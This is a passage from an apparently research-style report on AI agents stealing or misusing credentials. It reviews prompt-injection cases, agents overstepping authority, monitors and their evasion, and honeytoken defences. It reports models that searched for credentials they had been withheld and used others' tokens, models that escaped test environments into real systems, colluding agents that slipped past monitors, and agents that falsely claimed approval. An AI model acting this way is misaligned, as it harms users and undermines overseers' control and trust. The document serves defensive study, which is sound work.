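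The log of such a session would show a missing file followed by a broad read of environment variables. An assistant that needed one setting could have looked it up by name, as programs do all the time, so the size of the read is a better warning sign than the read itself.

Much about the case is uncertain. "Leaked" can mean that a password appeared in a chat or a log, which is less serious than a stranger obtaining it. The headline is also based on the assistant's confession, and agents' accounts of their own actions can be wrong, as Ash's report of a deleted email showed. The story is tagged with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, which suggests that the vendor supplied the example.

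The repetition over ten sessions fits a known weakness. An agent that starts each session afresh won't remember an earlier warning unless someone stores it where the agent will read it. An agent can also lose a rule within a session. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest deletions in her inbox but not to act without approval. The agent began deleting messages, apparently after losing the rule when it condensed a large amount of mail to fit its context window. An instruction not to read secrets could be lost in the same way, but a permission set outside the model would stay in force.

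Other cases are harder to classify. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a laptop. The agent needed details about the company's AWS account and used the engineer's credentials, since the engineer was already signed in. The engineer might have approved if asked. There may have been no leak, but AWS's records would attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. The article promotes a product for controlling agents' access.

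SmarterArticles also reports that, across thousands of test runs, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases. This figure covers overstepping of any kind, so the rate for credentials alone could be much lower or higher.

### Laboratories' reports of unprompted searches

AI developers have described their own models looking for credentials they had not been given. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model was asked to tag someone on a code-review page but wasn't logged in. It searched the computer, found an access token that it recognised as another person's, and used it. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes early versions that searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials Anthropic had deliberately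 withheld.

Both cases follow the same course as the failed test run in the four-agent example. In the code-review case, the token's owner would also have seen someone else acting under their name.

Several incidents in 2026 reached outside organisations. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports on a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. In one case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and in another, an agent tried to persuade a maintainer of such a project to approve a change. The agents didn't have to escape their test environment, because it gave them more access than the testers meant them to use.

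Bhushan contrasts this with OpenAI's research evaluations, in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them and entered other companies' systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, said the intruder collected credentials and moved between its internal computer clusters. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems from test set-ups run by outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

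No criminal directed these models, but Hugging Face would have seen much the same traces as in a criminal attack, so an investigator with only its logs could probably not tell the difference. The developers could, because they had the models' instructions and the record of each run.

The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, also doesn't apply to office work. These models had been given hacking exercises, so looking for weaknesses was part of the job, but they looked in the wrong places. The code-review case is a single episode, but it is better evidence about everyday use because the task gave the model no reason to break into anything.

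### What published reports leave out

Like red-team reports, accounts of product flaws mostly leave out failed attempts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent and agents' stored memories. These attacks are good evidence that skilled teams can find such flaws, but we can't tell from them how many products the teams tried first or how many other teams found nothing.

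Commercial interests also affect which attacks get reported, because a vendor has little reason to publicise an attack that ordinary access controls would have stopped. Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in the same article as its A2A demonstration, and HYPR and NordLayer sell protection against the problems they describe. The demonstrations can still be sound, and Unit 42 published enough of its logs for readers to follow what happened.

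Counting the reports creates further errors. Unit 42 and Zenity both reported AgentCore's broad default roles, so counting each report would give two flaws where there was largely one. Counting CVE numbers instead would give none for the roles and two for BeyondTrust's package names, although the second CVE was for a way around the patch for the first.

Developers' own reports are uneven too. Several of the credential searches described here come from Anthropic's reports, partly because it publishes long system cards. A company that examines its models less closely, or publishes less, will appear to have fewer incidents.

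Successful thefts are probably the largest gap in these reports. EchoLeak needed no click, the A2A attack delivered the briefing the user had asked for, and the counterfeit mail tool sent every message correctly, so a victim of any of these might notice nothing at the time. If a thief uses the stolen key weeks later, the first visible event is a login with a valid credential, which the investigator may record as an ordinary stolen password. The investigator could find the connection in the agent's log, if the company recorded the original session and hasn't deleted it.

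## Monitors that read messages and tool calls

If a company records its agents' messages and tool calls, a monitor can check those records for signs of credential theft before a stolen key turns up somewhere else. It can do this while the agents work, blocking a suspicious tool call before it runs, or review the records afterwards. In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as suspicious, which is difficult because most signs of an attack also occur in honest work.

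### Warning signs of data theft

One sign is an agent that reads more than its task needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, gives the example of an agent that failed to log in partway through a task. The agent then began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys. The monitor blocks such searches because the keys may belong to a different task. No attacker caused this search, but an injected instruction could cause the same behaviour.

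Another sign is text formatted like a secret. Many API keys have a fixed length or prefix, so a program can look for them in an email, a web address or any other parameter of a tool call. A match can be harmless, since programs log in by sending a key to the service that issued it. Anthropic's monitor therefore makes an exception for standard logins.

Whether a transfer is a theft often depends on its destination. By default, Anthropic's monitor trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own storage and internal services. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor also checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before an agent sends code there. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but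 the monitor blocked the attempt.

A monitor has to check the order of events to detect that an agent changed its behaviour after reading untrusted content. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes rules for such sequences. One rule checks for sensitive data entering an agent's context window and a later attempt to send data out, steps that can each be normal on their own.

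### Warning signs in messages between agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems, lists signs that one agent is manipulating another. They include requests to leave the assigned task or ignore standing instructions, attempts to give the receiving agent a new role, and pressure to do something it wouldn't normally do. Claims of authority are another sign, as Microsoft's false auditors showed.

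An honest orchestrator also assigns roles and changes tasks, so these signs can cause false alarms. They can also be missing from a real attack, as in Microsoft's relay test, where the intermediary's friendly questionnaire contained none of them. An agent can also make a false claim of authority without an attacker being involved. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, found cases in ordinary coding sessions where an agent falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved its work.

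Sometimes an agent's action is easier to judge than the message that led to it. Zhang, Yang and Xu simulated a group of agents handling a company's security alerts. A phishing email contained instructions presented as coming from a trusted source. Without a monitor, the agents added the sender to the approved list, released the quarantined mail and reported the attack as resolved. With a monitor, a rule selected the change to the approved list for inspection, and a language model traced it to the email and blocked the change. The first agent mostly handled routine alerts, and the clearest evidence of the attack appeared at the next agent.

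### The signs in the four-agent example

The hostile run in the four-agent example contains most of these signs, but each has a possible innocent cause.

| Warning sign | Where it appears | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change after untrusted content | The research agent's summary includes a step unrelated to the library's changes | The documentation asks for a real extra step |
| Peer message that reassigns a role or claims authority | Possibly nowhere, since the step arrives as an ordinary instruction from the real orchestrator | The orchestrator has changed the plan |
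| Read outside the task's scope | The coding agent reads the variable that holds the key | A failed test run needs the setting |
| Secret-shaped text | The coding agent's message, the orchestrator's message and the email | The string is a placeholder or a file's checksum |
| Unfamiliar destination | The second address in the orchestrator's message and in the mail agent's tool call | The team leader has a new colleague |

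The email is the easiest step to judge because it contains a string formatted like a key and is addressed to an unknown outside recipient. A monitor could block it without working out how the attack began. Anthropic similarly argues that sending environment variables to an outside address conflicts with the user's request, whatever prompted the action. But a monitor that waits for the last step protects the company only if no other agent can send data out.

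A monitor can check only what the system records. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging messages with their times and routes, agents' actions, and every read or write of shared memory. Memory matters because a monitor may record an action without the stored memory that prompted it, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. They also warn that figures averaged over a team can hide one agent's unusual behaviour. If the company tracked only the total number of variables its four agents read, one extra read would be hard to notice.

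### How different monitors decide

The simplest monitors match patterns, comparing a message or tool call with fixed rules such as the format of a key or a list of approved addresses. They are fast, use little compute and always give the same result for the same input, but they miss anything the rules don't describe. Such rules missed most of the leaks in AgentLeak, which were paraphrases, but they are better suited to detecting credentials.

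A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. It can generalise beyond fixed rules, but training it to find more attacks may also make it flag more harmless work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers planted harmful edits in the software around agents and asked several models to find them. Extra training raised the share of these edits that one small model located from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the trained model also wrongly flagged 81.2% of harmless changes. The two best general-purpose models, given only written instructions, wrongly flagged about 10%. The study tested software tampering, so its rates don't apply directly to credential theft.

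A language model can also judge one action at a time, using written criteria to return a verdict or a score for each message or tool call. It can recognise a suspicious transfer that no rule describes, but every check costs money and delays the agent. It also lacks the context of earlier actions. For example, a request to read an environment variable may be reasonable after a failed test but strange after a visit to a web page.

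A guardian is a language model that also receives the history. This lets it compare an action with what came before, but the history can contain misleading text. Anthropic found that its monitor became worse at catching unauthorised actions when it received the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls. The company now gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't persuade the monitor with justifications and hostile web pages don't reach it. But the monitor then can't always tell where a value in a tool call came from.

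When the user's messages were also removed, the monitor missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. More context isn't always better, and the most useful part may be the original request. Anthropic calls this monitor a classifier, although it is a general language model with written criteria.

### ORBIT's comparison of monitors

ORBIT, published in September 2026, tests several of these approaches on the same tasks. In its main coding experiment, GPT-5.4 agents worked simultaneously on different issues in one code repository. In one version, the researchers instructed a single compromised agent to plant a security flaw while doing its normal work. In another, two agents colluded, each contributing a part of the flaw that was harmless on its own.

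The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the agents. It received one message or tool call at a time, with no history, and scored each one for suspicion from 0 to 1. The system blocked anything that scored 0.5 or more. The guardian used the same model and threshold but also received the agent's earlier messages. The researchers ran 50 tasks in each condition.

| Defence | Compromised agent succeeded | Colluding pair succeeded | Issues resolved without an attack |
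|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor judging single actions | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian with the agent's history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Separate model that summarises tool results | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. With only 50 tasks, the exact effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 46 to 74 points. Against the colluding pair, the measured effect was zero, with an interval from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. No other defence clearly reduced collusion either.

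Hagag and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the attack, because a single compromised agent eventually has to write something suspicious, while each colluding agent's edit can look like normal work. The guardian's extra context didn't help, probably because the guardian kept a separate history for each agent and so never compared the two halves of the flaw. The published criteria for both monitors describe injected instructions and compromised agents but not collusion, so adding collusion might have improved the result.

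The attack in the four-agent example also spreads over several agents, but one email contains both the key and the unknown address. A monitor that judges single actions might therefore catch this attack, though it couldn't catch ORBIT's colluding pair.

### The price of a stricter threshold

In the runs without an attacker, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of the 50 tasks (28%). Agents usually recovered by trying another approach. The share of issues they resolved fell by 3.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With a higher threshold, the monitor wrongly blocked fewer actions but let more attacks through.

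| Threshold | Compromised agent succeeded, with monitor | False blocks by monitor | Compromised agent succeeded, with guardian | False blocks by guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

With the monitor's threshold raised to 0.9, the compromised agent succeeded in 30% of tasks, compared with 72% without a monitor. The system therefore kept 42 of the 60 percentage points of security gain, while false blocks fell from 27 to 3. The loss seems smaller than Hagag and colleagues describe, since they write that raising the threshold gives up most of the gain. A company whose staff have to investigate every block might reasonably choose the higher setting.

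The compromised agent was planting flaws in code, so the result applies to credential theft only by analogy. A monitor can see dangerous code in the edit itself, but reading a key to pass to an attacker can look identical to reading it for a test. The monitor might therefore do worse when the agent reads the key and better when the agent sends it out.

ORBIT's browser tests are somewhat more relevant because their harmful requests include credential access and data theft, among other harms. In these tests, the single-action monitor cut the attack success rate for the open model Qwen3-235B from 36% to 10%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 94% to 85%, though the sample was too small to be sure the drop was real. These attacks came from users who openly asked for something harmful, so they don't test injected messages.

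Attackers who adapt to a monitor lower its detection rate. ORBIT's attacks followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

### Checking only some of the actions

ORBIT's monitor examined every action, which becomes expensive when hundreds of agents run at once. Zhang, Yang and Xu tested a cheaper method, in which pattern rules select which actions a language model examines. The model then reads the agent's recent history and can block the action before it runs.

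A second language model wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions, starting from a simple version and revising both after seeing its mistakes on practice runs. The system kept a revision only if it raised the score

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

where TPR is the share of unsafe runs detected, FPR is the share of safe runs wrongly flagged, and C/C₀ is the cost relative to the starting version. This rewards accuracy much more than savings, since even halving the cost is worth only as much as a 5-point rise in detection.

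The researchers tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. Some agents had followed malicious requests, and others had carried out harmless requests carelessly.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
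| Revised rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut the cost by about 69% and lowered detection by about 9 points. They also appeared to raise fewer false alarms, but this is less certain because the difference comes from four runs out of 68. The same system wrongly flagged 24.2% of a separate set of 33 safe runs, so it might produce far more false alarms elsewhere than it did in the main results.

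The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it checked every action, rather than just those the rules selected. In five of them, the rules hadn't selected the action that showed the run was unsafe. In the other five, the model checked the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better logs would have helped in two cases, where the record identified the button the agent clicked only by a number, so no rule could identify the button.

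The study also includes a small test of credential theft, in which an outside agent tried to get the key to a vault by messaging the public-facing agent of a simulated multi-agent system. The monitor flagged every attack run in this scenario and in a second one, where a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. The monitor used over 80% fewer tokens than checking every action would.

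Two simulated scenarios are too few to establish a detection rate. Anthropic supplied the auditing model, and its safety filters sometimes refused to process a request, mostly when the run was malicious. Zhang and colleagues counted these refusals as detections, so the scores may overstate how well the monitor itself recognises malicious runs.

### Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a monitor in everyday use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each risky action, and they approved 93% of the requests. In March 2026 the company introduced "auto mode", in which a monitor makes the decision. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August.

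The monitor has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides. Most harmless actions pass the first stage, so the slower check is needed only occasionally.

The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, while the full system, which adds a second stage, wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also increased the share of harmful actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority.

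The real cases were harder because users had often said something that partly covered the action. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a set of code changes hasn't necessarily allowed it to overwrite the project's history. The monitor usually recognised that such an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

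Other tests of the same monitor gave very different results.

| Test | Share of harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (March) | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of exceeded authority (March) | 17% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers (August) | 11% |
| Attacks by an outside red team, before improvements (August) | 12% |
| Attacks by an outside red team, after improvements (August) | 7% |
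| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside stress test that produced the 81% figure. The researchers deliberately chose software and server management scenarios in which the user's permission was unclear. Many of the risky actions never reached the monitor, because its design lets agents edit files in the current project without a check. The result suggests that the monitor is much weaker where permission is unclear, but it is little evidence of how well the monitor catches open theft.

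The red-team figures come from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. It gave Anthropic examples of successful attacks, then tested the improved monitor on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. The monitor caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, which is good evidence that the improvement was general. The 7% combines both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the monitor.

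#### Comparison with human approval

An imperfect monitor may still catch more dangerous commands than the person it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less careful with practice, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

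The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's data was at stake. The drop during a session is better evidence of fatigue, because the earlier and later results come from the same artificial setting. It also fits the approval fatigue that Microsoft's red teams exploited in deployed products.

An attack success rate alone can't measure how much a monitor contributes. In a test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% without the extra safeguards, so the monitor had almost nothing left to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison, because attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

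#### Checks when one agent delegates to another

Anthropic's auto mode guards against misplaced trust between agents by checking delegated work twice. The first check compares the task with what the user asked for when the orchestrator hands it over. An agent that receives a task from an orchestrator treats it as the user's request, and a monitor attached only to that agent would do the same. The second check reviews the receiving agent's actions before its results go back, in case something the agent read has compromised it.

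In the four-agent example, the first check would compare the orchestrator's message to the coding agent with the employee's request to update the library. Nothing in that request would justify the step that requires the key, so the check can block the task at this point. The check on returning results only adds a warning, and the orchestrator might still act on the results despite it. Anthropic gives no separate detection rate for either check.

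### Reviewing work after it has finished

Some monitors review completed work instead of blocking actions. This offline monitoring doesn't slow the agents down, and the monitor can use the whole session as evidence. It can't prevent a key from being leaked, but an early alarm may let the owner revoke the key before a thief uses it.

Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million coding-agent tasks with a prototype of this kind, which passes suspicious events to human reviewers. Most of the flagged events didn't involve hostile intent, and many came from agents that had misunderstood their instructions. The company used the findings to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. This monitor can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

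These results show what a monitor finds at a company that deploys its own agents, but not how many attacks it misses. The share of attacks detected can't be calculated because nobody knows how many hostile events occur in a million ordinary tasks. Controlled tests use a known number of attacks, but mix them with harmless work in artificial proportions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search, in which Anthropic looked for cases where models had reached the open internet during tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, for closer review. Even so, Anthropic did not discover one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August. Old logs can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time, provided the company has kept them and can afford to process them.

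A monitor's coverage matters as much as its quality. Anthropic lists several kinds of internal monitoring in a risk report, including automatic review of coding sessions and checks on proposed code changes. But ai.rud.is (2026), commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, notes that offline monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. In one incident, Anthropic couldn't confirm part of its account because no monitoring record existed. If a monitor checks half of all sessions and catches 90% of the attacks in them, it catches only 45% of attacks overall, assuming attacks are equally common in the unchecked sessions.

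### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 10 are hostile. A monitor that catches 90% of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 1.5% of the harmless ones raises 9 true alarms and about 1,500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 168 is real.

In general, if a share b of calls is hostile, the monitor catches a share t of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

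bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 10 hostile calls would add only one true alarm and staff would still have 1,500 false alarms to examine. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 1.5% to about 0.009%.

The rates in controlled tests don't reveal this problem because the tests contain so many attacks. More than half of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' main test were unsafe, so their best rules would produce about 59 true alarms for every 4 false ones. An engineer who judged the monitor by that ratio would greatly underestimate the share of false alarms in an ordinary office, where attacks are much rarer.

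False alarms also accumulate over a long task. Suppose each harmless action has a 1.5% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others. After 22 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.985²², or about 28%. ORBIT's monitor disrupted the same share of harmless tasks, but the 1.5% rate is hypothetical and doesn't come from ORBIT.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain tasks. ORBIT's monitor made 27 false blocks, which affected only 14 of the 50 tasks. If they had fallen at random, they would have affected about 21. This is probably because some tasks call for several actions that look suspicious, or because an agent retries a blocked action in a similar form. Clustering leaves more tasks unaffected, but it can make a few kinds of legitimate work very frustrating.

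*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included an action that Anthropic's monitor had blocked, and presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. It may be, and a Gusto engineer said that the blocks he saw made sense. But at Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action were harmless. Someone would have to examine the blocks to find out how many were justified.

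The share of alarms that are true also depends on what the company counts as a true alarm. In the Transluce study of 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. A monitor meant to find any unauthorised behaviour, whether or not an attacker caused it, therefore has far more real cases to find than one meant to find only attacks. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 sessions contain such behaviour, and that the monitor has the same rates as before, catching 90% of those sessions and wrongly flagging 1.5% of the rest. It would raise 1,800 true alarms and 1,470 false ones. Many of the events that Google's reviewers found were unauthorised behaviour with no attacker involved.

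### How context and severity reduce the burden

A second check can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Anthropic's second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false flags, but it also dismissed about 4% of the artificial thefts the first stage had caught. If a second stage did as well in the illustration with 10 hostile calls, the 1,500 false alarms would fall to about 70, and between 8 and 9 true alarms would remain. Anthropic's second stage dismissed more of the real cases of exceeded authority, about 11% of those the first stage had flagged.

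Monitors can also get context by combining signs. The company in the four-agent example might record every unusual read of a variable without raising an alarm, then raise one if text in the format of a key later goes to a new address. This combination wouldn't occur in the innocent run. If the key appeared in a message, the company would have reason to look more closely at the agents that handled it.

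Severity tiers reserve the strongest response for the most damaging actions. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* describes a plan under which low-risk actions may be reviewed afterwards, while high-risk ones may have to be blocked in real time. Anthropic's monitor applies a similar principle to data theft and is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

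Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 calls in the illustration send data to a new outside address, and all 10 hostile calls are among them. If the monitor raises urgent alarms only for this group, the same error rates give about 30 false alarms and 9 true ones. A person could examine all of them. But the company would learn of a theft only when the agent tried to send the data, so it would still need to log the earlier reads for investigators.

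Severity also depends on how easily someone can reverse the action. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 harm scale, overwriting a temporary file scores 0, deleting rows from a live customer database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A leaked password falls in between, depending on what it gives access to and how quickly the owner can cancel it.

Companies that use auto mode have added their own tiers. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the monitor not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when an agent works on live systems. In the four-agent example, Garner Health's rule would stop every email until the employee approved it, adding one approval to each report.

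The response to an alarm also affects how strict a monitor can be. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. A false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the task, so the company can use a stricter monitor. Zhang and colleagues' system shuts down any agent it flags, so the same false alarm would end the job.

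## Planted credentials, internal signals and slow leaks

A monitor that looks for suspicious text or actions can miss an attack that contains neither. In Microsoft's relay test, for example, private details leaked through answers to friendly questions. Chauhan and Revankar tested three signals that don't depend on hostile wording: the appearance of a planted fake credential, unusual activity inside the model before it answers, and how much of a secret a conversation has revealed in total. They call their system a research prototype and the results preliminary.

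### How a honeytoken raises an alarm

A honeytoken is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A defender leaves it where a thief would look, such as a configuration file, a code repository or an agent's context window. A program can search the agent's output for the fake. The defender can also create the fake on a service such as AWS and receive an alert when anyone tries to log in with it. The alert works even if nobody noticed the theft and the thief uses the credential from another computer.

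Planting a different fake key in each place helps trace a theft. Grafana Labs, a software company, plants some fake keys across its whole organisation and others in single code repositories, so an alarm can show which repository the thief entered (*Canary tokens*, 2025).

In the four-agent example, the company could add a fake key to the environment variables on the coding agent's machine. The test program looks up the real key by name, so it never reads the fake. If an agent copied all the variables, as the coding assistant that exposed working passwords did, the fake would appear in its context window. But an injected instruction that named the real variable would not set off an alarm.

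A honeytoken can also be a tool. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a fake entry for an agent's list of MCP servers. The alarm can go off when an agent connects to the server or only when it calls one of the fake tools. Organisations that already use MCP need the alarm to wait for a tool call, because their own agents may connect to every server on the list. In one of Thinkst's tests, company policy had disabled MCP in a coding program, but the agent read the entry and contacted the server another way. The alarm can expose an agent that gets around a restriction, as well as an intruder.

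### The chance that a thief takes a fake

Suppose a thief can see m real credentials and k fakes, can't tell them apart, and takes one at random. If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability β, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as

Pr(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The thief goes undetected 20% of the time by taking a real credential, and another 4% of the time by taking a fake that the detector misses. Ten more fakes would raise the chance of detection to 0.855, but no number of fakes can raise it above 0.95.

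Removing the real credentials from view is more effective. If the harness supplies every real key outside the context window, m is zero. The chance of detection is then 0.95 even with a single fake, and the thief gets nothing useful.

Many thieves take everything they find, which the formula doesn't cover. If a thief takes two of the ten credentials at random, the chance that at least one is fake is about 98%. But a thief who takes all ten also has both real keys, so the company has to cancel those two before the thief uses them.

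Chauhan and Revankar's detector found 99% of single leaked honeytokens in a small set of scenarios, but that figure is a poor guide to how many attacks honeytokens catch. In a broader test on held-out attack prompts, searching the output for honeytokens caught only 30% of attacks, though it raised no false alarms. Many of those attacks probably leaked no honeytoken, or leaked one in an altered form.

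### When the fakes are recognisable

If a thief can identify the real credential, for example from a settings file that names the key for the payment system, the factor k/(m + k) falls to zero, however many fakes there are. Chauhan and Revankar treat such clues as setup mistakes that their formula doesn't cover. But they can be hard to avoid, because an agent that handles credentials itself has to know which one belongs to which tool.

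A fake credential can also look wrong. Chauhan and Revankar generate fakes using a simple model of which characters tend to follow each other in each credential format. The model learns from real credentials, so they add random noise to its counts to limit how much any single one can influence the fakes. This protects the real credentials but doesn't guarantee that the fakes are convincing.

A fake credential's surroundings matter as much as its characters. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), fakes made from templates don't follow a particular organisation's naming habits, and both defenders' and attackers' scanning tools can detect them. Tracebit, a company that sells honeytokens, warns that AI can search large amounts of data for details that don't fit, such as a credential that nobody has used for six months.

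Specialists disagree about how well agents can spot fakes. The training organisation SANS says that agents can't easily tell valid credentials or systems from fake ones. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots (entire fake systems) 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Both can be right, since an agent may not look for fakes unless someone tells it to.

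### Honeytokens in real attacks

Honeytokens have detected real thefts. In April 2025, an attacker took secrets from Grafana Labs' code repositories and ran a common scanning program to find out which ones worked. The program tried an AWS key that Grafana had planted as a honeytoken, which set off an alarm and gave the company its first sign of the intrusion. Grafana contained the attack within minutes and found no access to production systems or customer data. A free honeytoken would not have raised the alarm, because the scanner recognises those without trying them. A few employees had also set off alarms by accident before the company announced that it was using honeytokens.

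*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes a faster theft. On 29 August 2026, a machine took 17 sets of fake AWS credentials from a decoy computer and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. Changing credentials every night would have been hours too late to prevent this. Every attempt to use an AI model failed because the fake credentials had no permissions. The attacker also searched for files where coding agents keep their keys.

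Secrets in a context window can also leak through the company that runs the model. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reported in November 2026 that the security firm Dragos had sent about two million prompts, each with its own fake secrets. Attackers stole some of these secrets at three AI providers and used them, in some cases even though Dragos had selected a setting that tells providers not to keep the data.

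These cases show that honeytokens catch thieves, but none of the thieves was clearly an AI agent. The thief in hrbrmstr's account was a script posing as various AI companies' web crawlers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended honeytokens because an agent that doubts a credential has to slow down. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) lists eleven points in that incident where Tracebit's products might have raised an alarm. Cox works for Tracebit and made these predictions after the incident.

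### Tests against AI agents

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a simulated service that leaked a real key and had small open models try to export the service's records. In two exploratory runs, fake credentials placed elsewhere on the service had no effect because the agent found the real key and never looked at them. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service with a 4-billion-parameter model.

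| Version of the service | Agent exported the records | Service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

The fake credential detected the attack in 19 of 20 runs, but closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. Ghifiardi had told the agent where to look, so this result doesn't show how often an agent would find a fake by itself.

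An innocent agent can also use a planted credential. In a further test with several agents, one had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found, and lost its access. Honeytoken alarms are usually reliable because honest users have no reason to touch a fake credential, but an agent may try any credential that looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in these tests.

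Tracebit has tested more capable models. Its *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that an AI attack program touched a honeytoken in all 59 runs in an AWS environment, usually within five minutes. But a honeytoken alarm doesn't stop an attack unless someone responds to it. In the baseline runs of Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents achieved at least one of their goals in 70 of 71 runs, even though the environment contained standard honeytokens.

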